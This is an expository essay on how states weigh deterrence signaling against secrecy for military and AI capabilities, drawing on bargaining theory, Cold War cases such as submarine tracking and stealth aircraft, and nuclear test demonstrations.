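# Deterrence Signaling versus Secrecy in State AI Programs

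## What deterrence requires and what secrecy protects

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or that the consequences will outweigh the gain. It depends on what the adversary believes, so it is hard to combine with secrecy, which governments use to protect many of their most valuable weapons and intelligence tools. Militaries have long had to decide how much to reveal about their capabilities, and the same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI).

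The usual illustration of why a deterrent must not be secret is Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador tells the Americans about the machine only after a rogue American general has launched an attack. Dr. Strangelove points out that such a machine loses its whole purpose if its owners keep it secret. The machine worked as its builders intended, but it could not deter the Americans because they had never heard of it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the scene to introduce a problem that real governments face.

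The Soviets in the film could have announced their machine without weakening it, since it would have gone off just the same. Real governments often have some capabilities that work only while the other side doesn't know about them. A state gets no deterrence from such a capability if it keeps it hidden, but may soon lose the capability if it reveals it. Announcing a capability is also not always enough to deter, because the other side may not believe the announcement. When the American general Buck Turgidson hears about the Doomsday Machine, he dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick".

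### Punishment, denial and belief

A state can deter an adversary in two main ways. It can threaten to impose costs after the adversary acts (deterrence by punishment), or convince the adversary that the act will not achieve its aim (deterrence by denial). RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* gives a military example of each: placing more strike forces nearby signals punishment, while an ability to reinforce a threatened area quickly signals denial.

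The encyclopedia entry *Deterrence theory* puts the adversary's decision as an inequality. Deterrence holds when

(probability that the deterrer carries out its threat × cost of the threatened action) > (probability that the attack succeeds × benefit of success).

Punishment affects the left side of the formula by making retaliation more severe or more likely. Denial affects the right side by making success less likely. But every quantity in the formula is the adversary's estimate, so a secret weapon can greatly change the true values without changing the estimates.

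Defense Priorities (2025), a foreign-policy institute that favors fewer American commitments abroad, argues that deterrence depends on the adversary perceiving both capability and will. Henry Kissinger expressed the same idea as the product of capability, will, and belief, a formula that *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) takes up in discussing military secrecy. If any of the three is zero, so is deterrence. The Doomsday Machine had capability and, because it was automatic, hardly needed will, but it lacked the adversary's belief.

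Will is harder to establish than it may look. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that military strength alone does not persuade others that a state would fight abroad at great cost and risk; the state must also intend to fight and communicate that intention persuasively. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Schelling's work to add the condition of reassurance, meaning that the adversary must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. If a display of strength convinces a rival that it will suffer whatever it does, the rival has no reason to hold back.

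### What secrecy protects

Governments still have good reasons to keep their capabilities and programs secret. The most familiar is surprise, because an enemy that does not know a weapon exists cannot train or position forces to meet it. Secrecy also delays countermeasures, the steps a rival takes to reduce the effect of a capability it has learned about. It slows copying, since a rival that learns something is possible, and roughly how, can skip many dead ends. It can also protect an immature program from attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose argument Lonergan summarizes, think a rival's approach to superintelligent AI could create an opening for a disarming strike.

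How much a state loses by disclosing a capability depends on what kind it is. A new tank or missile still works after an opponent learns about it, but a clandestine capability loses much or all of its effect once the adversary knows how it works. Green and Long cite the alleged American "left of launch" effort to neutralize North Korean missiles with cyber and electronic warfare techniques. If North Korea's engineers understood which weaknesses those techniques exploited, they could fix them.

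In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines very successfully, but its leaders said nothing about it because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring later told Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the tracking ability it lost.

Disclosure can weaken both tanks and clandestine capabilities, though it usually weakens the latter more. A rival who hears of a new tank gun, for example, can fit thicker armor. AI probably includes both kinds of capability. Software that sorts satellite photographs quickly still works after a rival finds out about it, but a method for fooling one particular sensor may stop working when the sensor is next updated.

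The Pentagon has tried to use both disclosure and secrecy. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That distinction is sensible, but it does not settle which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. Green and Long propose deciding by how hard a capability is to replace and how easily the rival can counter it. Holmes adds that a state need not reveal or conceal a capability entirely. It can persuade others that its forces can hit ships at a given distance and still withhold the technical data on the missile and its sensors.

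Secrecy can also hurt the government that practices it, even in purely military terms. American "special access programs" restrict knowledge of a capability to a short list of people, and Green and Long report that many participants in classified war games are not on the list. Organizers ask them to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Holmes argues that if the operators of a secret weapon never practice under realistic conditions, the weapon may disappoint when they use it.

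### Why rivals discount bare claims

A state usually can't escape this dilemma by announcing that it has a powerful capability and keeping the details secret. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argues that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and he asks why rational leaders sometimes miss it.

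Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing something they both want. Let *p* be the probability that A would win a war, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of fighting, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes to gamble, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both than war. His example is a dispute over $100 in which each side has an even chance of winning and fighting costs each $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

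Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80 and will accept nothing less, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. With these numbers, the same is true whenever both sides put their own chances above 70 percent.

Fearon traces such disagreements to private information, meaning what a state alone knows about its forces, plans or willingness to fight. Sharing this information would help both sides find a settlement, but each side also wants good terms for itself, so it has reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or discourage a challenge. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

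Once both sides understand these incentives, statements alone reveal little. Fearon adds to his model an announcement by B about what it would fight for, made before A decides how much to seize. B can make this announcement, a form of cheap talk, without penalty whether or not it is true. If A took less after hearing a tough statement, B would make one even if it were false. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand whatever B says, so the risk of war does not change. Fearon acknowledges that this result has limits, since states that deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations can build reputations, and in some kinds of bargaining even cheap talk conveys information.

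The crisis of July 1914 is an example of this discounting. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he meant it. But the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change minds in Berlin.

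What can carry information is a costly signal, an act that a state without the claimed strength or intention would find too expensive to imitate. The expense has to separate the strong from the bluffers; an act that a weak state could afford just as easily would prove nothing. Fearon lists five common methods:

- building weapons
- mobilizing troops
- signing alliance treaties
- supporting troops in a foreign country
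- making public commitments that leaders would pay for at home if they broke them

Some signals require a state to spend money immediately, while others lead to losses only if the state backs down. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, applies the second idea to AI policy, where a government might make a pledge and accept political, reputational or financial losses if it breaks it.

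Most of the methods on Fearon's list are better at showing will than at showing what a secret weapon can do. A rival cannot learn from a treaty, for example, whether its own submarines can be tracked. To prove a clandestine capability, a state usually has to reveal some of it, and so loses part of that capability. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* notes a similar difficulty for AI, where costly signals create tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

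The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, a roundtable on his work. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic warning. An index carries its own evidence, because observers believe it to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". A missile that flies its full range in view of a rival's radar is an index of range. His Columbia colleague Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, matches the pair to the modern terms cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose, since a signal in Jervis's sense can also be costly, and an index persuades mainly because it is hard to manipulate, and only while observers believe that it is. Jervis also studied how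 states manipulate indices. Good indices are hard to find for AI, because outsiders can see a data center far more easily than they can judge the model running inside it.

Japan's position before its 1904 war with Russia illustrates the conflict between deterrence and secrecy. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own largely untested army had improved. Most historians of the case think Tokyo would have accepted a compromise. But Fearon explains that Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and could not reveal how it planned to win without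 making victory less likely. Fearon also quotes the historian Ian Nish, who suggests that Russia's low opinion of the Japanese army may have come partly from that army's deliberate secrecy. If so, the secrecy that protected Japan's plans also made Russia harder to deter.

The case fits the theory well but is weaker evidence than it first appears. Fearon calls the link between concealed capabilities and disagreements about power plausible, but says nobody had yet worked out its theoretical logic. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, also objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why any particular war began comes close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Private information made a peaceful bargain harder to find in 1904, but more openness would not necessarily have produced one.

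### What counts as a state AI program

A state AI program is any AI that a government builds, buys or directs for military, intelligence or strategic use, including models that private companies make for those purposes. Governments worried about each other's AI long before it could do much. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, notes that the CIA was concerned about Soviet work on AI in 1964. By 2025 the American military was increasingly using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis and decision support during deployments, according to an article that CSET describes.

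A discussion of state AI programs has to include companies because they build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Lonergan says such systems require complex algorithms, large quantities of good data and the computing power to process them. Technology companies have all of these, along with the engineers to combine them, and they can spread the expense over a large civilian market, whereas nuclear weapons have no civilian customers. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity because it is a general-purpose technology that improves many other things, from logistics to cyber operations, and is not a weapon in itself.

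A rival therefore has reason to count a company's model as part of its home country's power, even if the company has no military contract. Hickey (2024) explains in *The GPT Dilemma* that these models' broad abilities make a civilian one easy to repurpose for military use, so it is hard to tell why another state is developing or deploying them. But CSET points out that a company's motives may differ from those of the state where it is headquartered. A firm may publish an impressive test result to win customers, and a foreign defense ministry may read it as a message from the government. A government that wants to hide or advertise an ability may also depend on a company that prefers the opposite.

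### The audiences of a disclosure

Allies, the public and legislators, as well as rivals, watch what a state reveals. Allies want evidence that their protector can keep its promises, and some may reconsider their alignment if they do not get it. The public judges whether its government is strong, reckless or wasteful. Legislators may want proof that a program works before they renew its funding. A government can brief an ally or a legislative committee privately, but each new listener adds to the risk of a leak.

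These audiences also differ in what impresses them. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennas onto the upper decks, where anyone could see them, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable to observers without technical training, whose opinions still counted politically.

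A message that suits one audience can do harm with another. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly his government was backing Austria because he expected disclosure to make Germany look like the aggressor. He could then lose the support of the Social Democrats at home, and British opinion could turn further against him. Fearon suggests that, because of this concealment, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Berlin until about July 29, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

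## When it pays to reveal a secret capability and when to hide it

Many scholars have assumed that a state will hide any capability that depends on surprise. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen 2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the political scientist Robert Axelrod as an example. Axelrod thought a new weapon was most valuable for its effect in war, so he saw little reason to spoil that effect by revealing the weapon in peacetime.

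Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, accept that disclosure can ruin a clandestine capability, but they think this conclusion is too sweeping for great powers that may compete for decades without fighting each other. They argue that such a state is more likely to gain from revealing a capability if the state could replace it and the rival is likely to respond slowly or weakly.

### Replacing the capability and fixing the weakness

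Green and Long's theory has two variables, which together give four combinations. The first, uniqueness, is how hard it would be for the owner to replace a capability once a rival has countered it. For example, a state can risk losing one way of finding submarines only if it has others. The second is how easily the rival could remove the weakness that the capability exploits. In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says a rival may be able to fix a software flaw with a few lines of code, while flaws in physical equipment can take far longer to fix.

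| | The rival can respond quickly and cheaply | The rival's response would be slow, costly or half-hearted |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to replace** | Hide it (CANOPY WING; submarine tracking in the 1960s) | Unclear: depends on how long the fix would take |
| **Easy to replace** | Unclear: the owner can bear the loss, but the benefit may be brief | Reveal it (the Korean airliner intercepts) |

CANOPY WING was an alleged American electronic warfare program of the early 1980s, meant to disrupt the systems through which Soviet leaders commanded their forces, including their nuclear forces. Green and Long consider secrecy the obvious choice because the United States had no easy substitute for the program and the Soviets could probably have easily fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But the story comes from East German intelligence sources. If it is true, the Soviet bloc found out anyway, and the Soviets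 may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. It released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about how the airliner was lost. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful, but the United States had other sources. The Soviets would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption, and Green and Long think their powerful but rigid air defense service would have resisted major changes. The disclosure gave the United States a propaganda victory but had little to do with deterrence.

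Green and Long's main case is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines, because the United States hid this ability in one period and advertised it in another. In the 1960s both variables favored secrecy. American officials feared that the Soviets would quickly find a fix, and they believed that tracking gave them a warning of Soviet preparations for war that they could hardly get elsewhere.

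After John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy exposed the tracking of Soviet submarines, the Soviets built missiles with much longer ranges and kept their submarines close to home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. Holmes notes that the Soviets had long preferred a defensive posture, which the longer-range missiles let them adopt, so the leak may have been only one reason for the change.

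By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of their tracking ability, and naval leaders spoke about it much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. Long explains in the International Security interview that the Americans had become confident the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American methods. A former official told the two researchers that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American industrial and military strength too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well, although he says more about American reasoning than about Soviet reactions. He attributes the new openness entirely to the Soviets' difficulty in responding and does not say that the tracking had become easier to replace.

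Long believes that states gain most from revealing secret capabilities in peacetime. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability and persuade its rival to back down, but the rival could repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Unless the state can make its gain last, for example through a territorial settlement, it will have given up the capability for a short delay.

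### Showing that a weapon works without showing how

A state can sometimes put off choosing between revealing and hiding a capability by letting a rival see that it works while misleading the rival about how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft. In the early 1980s, French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, which showed most of what the KGB was collecting about Western technology. American officials could then plant false information where Soviet spies would find it. One of the chief architects of the CIA's deception campaign says the Pentagon introduced misleading details about stealth aircraft.

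In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Green and Long suggest that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence without giving away the method.

This evidence does not show how much the deception contributed, since the Soviets might have needed more time anyway. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, cites a 1985 American intelligence estimate that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. The analysts pointed to the limits of Soviet sensors, the huge investment in existing defenses and the slow pace of Soviet research and development. American intelligence had unusually good information. Adolf Tolkachev, a chief designer at a Soviet radar bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A government without such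 a source would find it much harder to judge how quickly its rival would respond.

Domestic politics also affected the timing of the stealth disclosures. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980, during a presidential campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for canceling the B-1 bomber. The program would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The Air Force declared its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988, just after another presidential election. The outcome fits Green and Long's theory, but officials had other reasons for choosing these dates.

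### A decision rule

A simple formula can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration and does not come from Green and Long. It uses the following quantities:

- *L* is what a war would cost the state without the capability.
- *A* is how much of that cost the capability would save.
- *q*₀ is the chance of war if the state hides the capability.
- *q*₁ is the chance of war if the state reveals it.
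- *r* is the share of *A* that survives the rival's countermeasures.
- *D* is the cost of diffusion, the spread of the capability to others by copying, theft or independent invention.

If the state hides the capability, its expected loss is *q*₀(*L* − *A*). If it reveals the capability, its expected loss is *q*₁(*L* − *rA*) + *D*. It should therefore reveal the capability if

*q*₀(*L* − *A*) − *q*₁(*L* − *rA*) > *D*.

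Suppose that a war would cause a loss of 100, the capability would reduce that loss by 40, and revealing it would lower the chance of war from 10 to 7 percent. Leaving diffusion aside for now, the expected loss if the state hides the capability is 0.10 × 60 = 6.0. If the state reveals it and half of its value survives countermeasures, the expected loss is 0.07 × 80 = 5.6, so the state should reveal it. If only a quarter survives, the expected loss is 0.07 × 90 = 6.3, so the state should keep it secret. The break-even value of *r*, the share that survives, is about 0.36.

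Even a small diffusion cost, *D*, can reverse the decision. When half of the capability's value survives, revealing it is better by only 0.4, so the state should hide it if *D* is more than 0.4. If *D* is 1, the state should reveal the capability only if more than about 71 percent of its value survives. If *D* is more than 1.8, the state should hide the capability even if the rival has no way to counter it.

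Uniqueness, in Green and Long's sense, affects *A*, which should include only the savings that the state's other tools could not provide. If *A* is 10 instead of 40, revealing the capability is better even if the rival can counter it completely, because the expected loss is 7.0 if the state reveals it and 9.0 if the state hides it. How easily the rival can respond determines *r*, which might be close to 1 for software that sorts satellite photographs and close to 0 for a method of fooling one particular sensor.

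When disclosure would destroy a capability completely, revealing it is worthwhile only if the chance of war falls by a larger proportion than *A*/*L*. In the first example, the chance must fall by more than 40 percent, from 10 percent to below 6 percent. The more such a capability would help in a war, the more deterrence a state should demand before revealing it.

No government could measure these quantities with much confidence. The chance of war after disclosure is especially uncertain, because the rival might not notice the disclosure or believe it. In that case *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and the state gains nothing. The formula also leaves out political gains like those from the Korean airliner intercepts. It assumes that a hidden capability stays hidden, which Walker's spying shows is not always true.

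### Revealing to make a rival waste money

Green and Long argue that a state has more reason to reveal a capability when its rival will respond weakly. But a state may also want a vigorous response if it uses up a lot of the rival's resources and achieves little. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute, makes this idea central to selective disclosure. The term means choosing which capabilities to reveal, how much of each, when and to whom.

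The Soviet Union was a good target for this approach because it cared so much about defending its airspace. Even after intercontinental missiles arrived, which air defenses could not stop, it kept spending about 15 percent of its military budget on air defense. The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly, and Mahnken says American strategists had good reason to expect it to encourage the Soviets to keep spending heavily. Money spent on radars and interceptors was not available for offensive weapons.

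He also describes "dead ends", demonstrations that lead a rival to invest in the wrong thing. The Soviets built the very expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile in response to American designs for fast, high-flying aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft. Its bombers came to rely on flying low, where the new Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them. A state can also reveal a capability that is losing its value, in the hope that the rival will spend money countering it and neglect newer systems.

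Mahnken suggests five considerations for deciding what to reveal:

- how much the rival thinks the capability changes the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react
- how quickly the rival can counter the capability
- how much effort a counter would take
- how soon the owner can take the next step in the competition

The last of these is related to uniqueness but concerns future systems. A state with better systems in development has less to lose by revealing its present one, even if it has no substitute yet.

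It is hard to prove that disclosures caused the Soviet waste. The XB-70 began as a real bomber program, so the Soviet spending may have been a lucky by-product. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, Mahnken counts the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2, a stealth bomber, among the successes of this approach. He reports that the Soviets increased their air defense budget by 8 percent a year after the F-117's deployment. But the Pentagon did not officially acknowledge the aircraft for its first five years of service. Brown's 1980 announcement, press reports, espionage and the openly developed B-1 could all have contributed to the increase.

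Outright bluffing carries additional risks. The Homing Overlay Experiments of 1983 and 1984 tested whether an American interceptor could hit an incoming missile. The directors secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth test, they removed the explosives and made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

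The Pentagon then ended the deception. After the early misses it could hardly present the system as reliable, and if the Soviets had discovered the trick, they might have doubted American technology in general. The deception was also hard to manage and took up staff time. Soviet leaders did take American missile defense seriously, but Mahnken's evidence concerns President Reagan's announcement of the program and the American reputation for technology. It does not show that the staged test made a difference.

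Mahnken doubts that the United States could use this approach as freely against China. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, so Washington could win even when it spent more than Moscow on a contest. Against China, he argues, each disclosure would have to cost the rival more than it cost the United States, and possibly far more. Rivals can use the same method, and he warns that the United States and its allies could waste money countering Chinese and Russian weapons that seem too good to be true.

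### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Like Long, Mahnken prefers disclosure in peacetime, because he thinks a new weapon is unlikely to override the political pressures that drive a crisis. Jensen and his CSIS colleagues are more optimistic about disclosure during a crisis. They use a formal model of a confrontation between an aggressor and a defender to identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense.

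In the first case, "reveal to substitute", disclosure takes the place of direct military pressure. This applies when one side is much stronger but its opponent behaves as if the two were closer to equal. Jensen imagines a standoff in the South China Sea in which the Philippines keeps challenging China. China could reveal a new weapon to correct Manila's view of the military balance, and so avoid a more confrontational show of force. The opponent has to notice the disclosure and draw the intended conclusion, so Jensen recommends accompanying it with diplomacy and other messages.

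When the two sides are about equally strong, the danger is a leader who is willing to gamble, and a state can "reveal to reduce risk". Jensen draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk in which people who believe they are losing take chances they would otherwise avoid. If economic decline or palace politics led Chinese leaders to impose a quarantine on Taiwan, the United States might demonstrate a hidden technology, instead of sending more carriers and bombers, to make those leaders reconsider the odds and to buy time for negotiation.

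A state can also "reveal to compensate" after a war elsewhere has damaged its reputation. Russia's poor performance in Ukraine led American officials to lower their estimates of its forces, so Jensen expected Russia to be more likely than the United States to show off new weapons in the following years. Conversely, if China concludes from other wars that American forces are weaker than it thought, it has less reason to reveal its own secrets. Jensen describes social media accounts, apparently linked to the Chinese Communist Party, that publicized American difficulties in stopping Houthi missiles. Such messages can make the United States look weaker without exposing any Chinese weapon.

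These conditions are useful, but most of the examples are hypothetical. The argument for revealing a weapon to a gambler is also weaker than the other two. A leader who takes risks because he fears losing power at home may already know that the military odds are bad, so better information may not change his mind. Even if the disclosure works, Long's objection still applies. The rival can use the time gained to fix its weaknesses, so the state needs the negotiations to produce a lasting result.

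### Why a strong state may choose to look weak

In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to prevent the United States from unifying Korea by force, yet it hid the army that might have deterred the Americans. By late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, but China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea over mountain roads. They hid during the day, and any who had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when aircraft appeared. On November 24 General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a massive Chinese counterattack defeated it. Schelling found the secrecy puzzling, since an open deployment might have persuaded the UN forces to stop farther south.

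*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) offers one explanation for why a strong state might hide its strength. During negotiations, the state wants its opponent to know how strong it is so that it can get better terms. But if war comes anyway, it would prefer an opponent who thought it was weak and did not prepare. In the Korean War, China's soldiers were vulnerable to American air power, so deploying them openly could have deterred the Americans or helped them destroy the Chinese army. A large army is not a clandestine capability, but it too may be much less effective against an enemy that is prepared.

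In Slantchev's model a challenger demands a share of a disputed prize. The challenger knows whether it is strong or weak, but its opponent does not. If the opponent rejects the demand, there is a war, and the opponent must decide whether to pay for extra mobilization. Mobilizing is worth the expense only against a strong challenger. The opponent therefore mobilizes if it thinks the probability that the challenger is strong is above a threshold:

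threshold = [*k* − (*w*ₙ − *w*ₐ)] / [(*s*ₙ − *s*ₐ) − (*w*ₙ − *w*ₐ)]

Here *k* is the cost of mobilizing, and *s* and *w* are the chances that a strong and a weak challenger would win. The subscript *n* means the opponent has not mobilized, and *a* means it has.

In an invented example, a strong challenger wins with probability 0.8 against an unprepared opponent and 0.5 against a prepared one, while a weak challenger wins with probability 0.4 and 0.35. Mobilizing reduces the opponent's payoff by a tenth of the prize's value, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by the same amount. The opponent then gains by mobilizing if it thinks the probability that the challenger is strong is above 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. Suppose it initially thinks the challenger is equally likely to be strong or weak.

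In the resulting equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, a weak challenger demands 58 percent of the prize and gets it. A strong challenger demands 70 percent three-quarters of the time. The opponent rejects this larger demand 40 percent of the time, and then mobilizes and fights. The rest of the time, the strong challenger also demands 58 percent, so the opponent can't tell it from a weak one. The strong challenger does equally well on average with either demand, because the larger one brings more if accepted but risks a war against a prepared opponent.

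In this example the smaller demand always leads to peace. That changes when a strong challenger would gain more from fighting even a prepared opponent than from settling for the smaller demand. It will then make the smaller demand only if the opponent might reject it and go to war unprepared, so the demand serves partly to lure the opponent into war.

Slantchev finds that a strong challenger feigns weakness less often as the advantage of surprise grows, because an opponent with more to fear from surprise will mobilize on weaker suspicion. In the example, if the challenger's chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises from 0.8 to 0.9, it feigns weakness about 17 percent of the time, down from 25 percent.

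A government therefore cannot safely treat a rival's failure to show strength as evidence of weakness. Slantchev also argues that democracies may be at a disadvantage in crises if public debate makes their resolve hard to hide, although other scholars praise this openness for making democratic threats believable. In the example, a weak challenger that cannot hide its weakness gets only 50 percent of the prize instead of 58. A strong one that always reveals itself must accept at least a 44 percent risk of war, compared with 40, to make the 70 percent demand credible.

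Slantchev calls his account of the Korean case stylized and acknowledges that war may already have been unavoidable by November. If so, China gave up little deterrence by hiding its army. His model shows why a strong state could rationally hide its strength, but it does not prove that Mao reasoned this way.

### Untested weapons and the risk of copying

The decision rule assumes that a hidden weapon will perform as well in war as its owner expects, but Holmes warns that secret weapons may disappoint if their operators cannot practice realistically. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun had little effect in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

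This objection can change the decision. Suppose that, in the earlier example, lack of practice reduces a hidden capability's savings from 40 to 30. Hiding the capability then costs 7.0. If disclosure allows proper training, revealing it still costs 6.3 even when it keeps only a quarter of its value, so the state should now reveal it.

But secrecy does not always prevent realistic testing. The Air Force secretly flew F-117 prototypes against real Soviet radar equipment. It also flew another stealth aircraft, TACIT BLUE, 135 times and did not acknowledge the program until 1996. This kind of secrecy is expensive. Security measures added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2.

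Holmes suggests that a state show what its forces can do but withhold the technical data, which is close to what Green and Long recommend. He sees China's navy doing this today. Its destroyers look like American ships with the Aegis air defense system, and Chinese specialists sometimes call them "China Aegis", but outsiders cannot tell in peacetime whether they perform as well. China gains political influence from this uncertainty. But it also limits deterrence, because a skeptical rival can decide the ships are worse than they look.

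Green and Long's variables concern the owner's ability to replace a capability and the rival's ability to counter it, but disclosure can also help other states copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed the risks of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long in the journal that published their theory. Diffusion can matter even when countermeasures are impossible, and the state that copies the capability may not be the one the disclosure was meant to deter.

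The history of stealth shows how useful open information can be to a rival. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, describes how engineers at the American company Northrop read translations of Soviet technical journals in the late 1960s and found Pyotr Ufimtsev's method for calculating how edges scatter radar waves. His theory helped the Americans shape aircraft that reflected less energy back to a radar, which made many Soviet air defenses obsolete. The Soviet military showed no interest in applying the theory to aircraft.

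Disclosures differ greatly in how much they help a copier, which is one reply to the diffusion objection. Disclosing the Korean airliner intercepts revealed that the United States could listen to Soviet pilots, but it did not help anyone build a stealth aircraft. Ufimtsev's papers contained a method that engineers elsewhere could use, even though they announced no weapon. Keeping the method secret therefore gives some protection against copying, though a rival that knows a problem has a solution may try harder to find one. The United States stopped treating its stealth research as open science and began to guard it closely in 1977, the year its first stealth prototypes flew.

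## Nuclear tests and other demonstrations of strength

A state can keep a weapon's design secret and still let other countries see the weapon work, as nuclear-armed states have done since 1945 by testing their bombs. A nuclear test is a capability demonstration, meaning a test, display or use that lets others judge what a weapon or system can do. It is unusually convincing because a country without a working bomb can hardly fake a test. Faking a 20-kiloton explosion would take 20,000 tons of TNT, which no government could easily collect and bury in secret.

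A formula from probability theory shows how much a demonstration should change a rival's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this if the state has the capability ÷ chance of seeing it if the state lacks the capability)

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a working bomb, which means odds of 1 to 4. It then records an explosion that is 1,000 times as likely to come from a country with a bomb as from one without. The odds become 250 to 1, or more than 99 percent. If the rival had only announced that it had a bomb, and would have been just as likely to say so without one, the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

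Other countries can also measure a test with their own instruments. Aircraft and ground stations collect radioactive particles and gases, and seismometers record the shock of an underground explosion. For explosions in hard rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists have used the approximate formula

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 6.1 corresponds to about 160 kilotons and a magnitude of 6.3 to about 290, so a small disagreement between seismometers makes a large difference to the estimated yield. The depth of the explosion and the type of rock add further uncertainty.

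A nuclear test proves that a weapon works without handing over its design. Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), argues that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. He thinks that once a rival knows this, it learns little more of value unless it gets blueprints, detailed photographs, production methods or an actual model. Tests do leak some information. American analysts learned from the debris of China's first test, in 1964, that the bomb used enriched uranium rather than the plutonium they had expected. The finding gave them some information about China's factories, but not enough for anyone to build a bomb.

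### The first bombs

The first proposal for a nuclear demonstration came before any bomb had exploded. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government to show the new weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control of nuclear weapons would require. A few days later a scientific panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer replied that it could not propose any technical demonstration likely to end the war.

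Officials also worried that a dud would encourage Japan to keep fighting, and they had almost no bombs to spare. Brodie notes that the two bombs dropped on Japan were the only ones in existence, with one more close to ready. Exploding one over a desert would have used half the stock.

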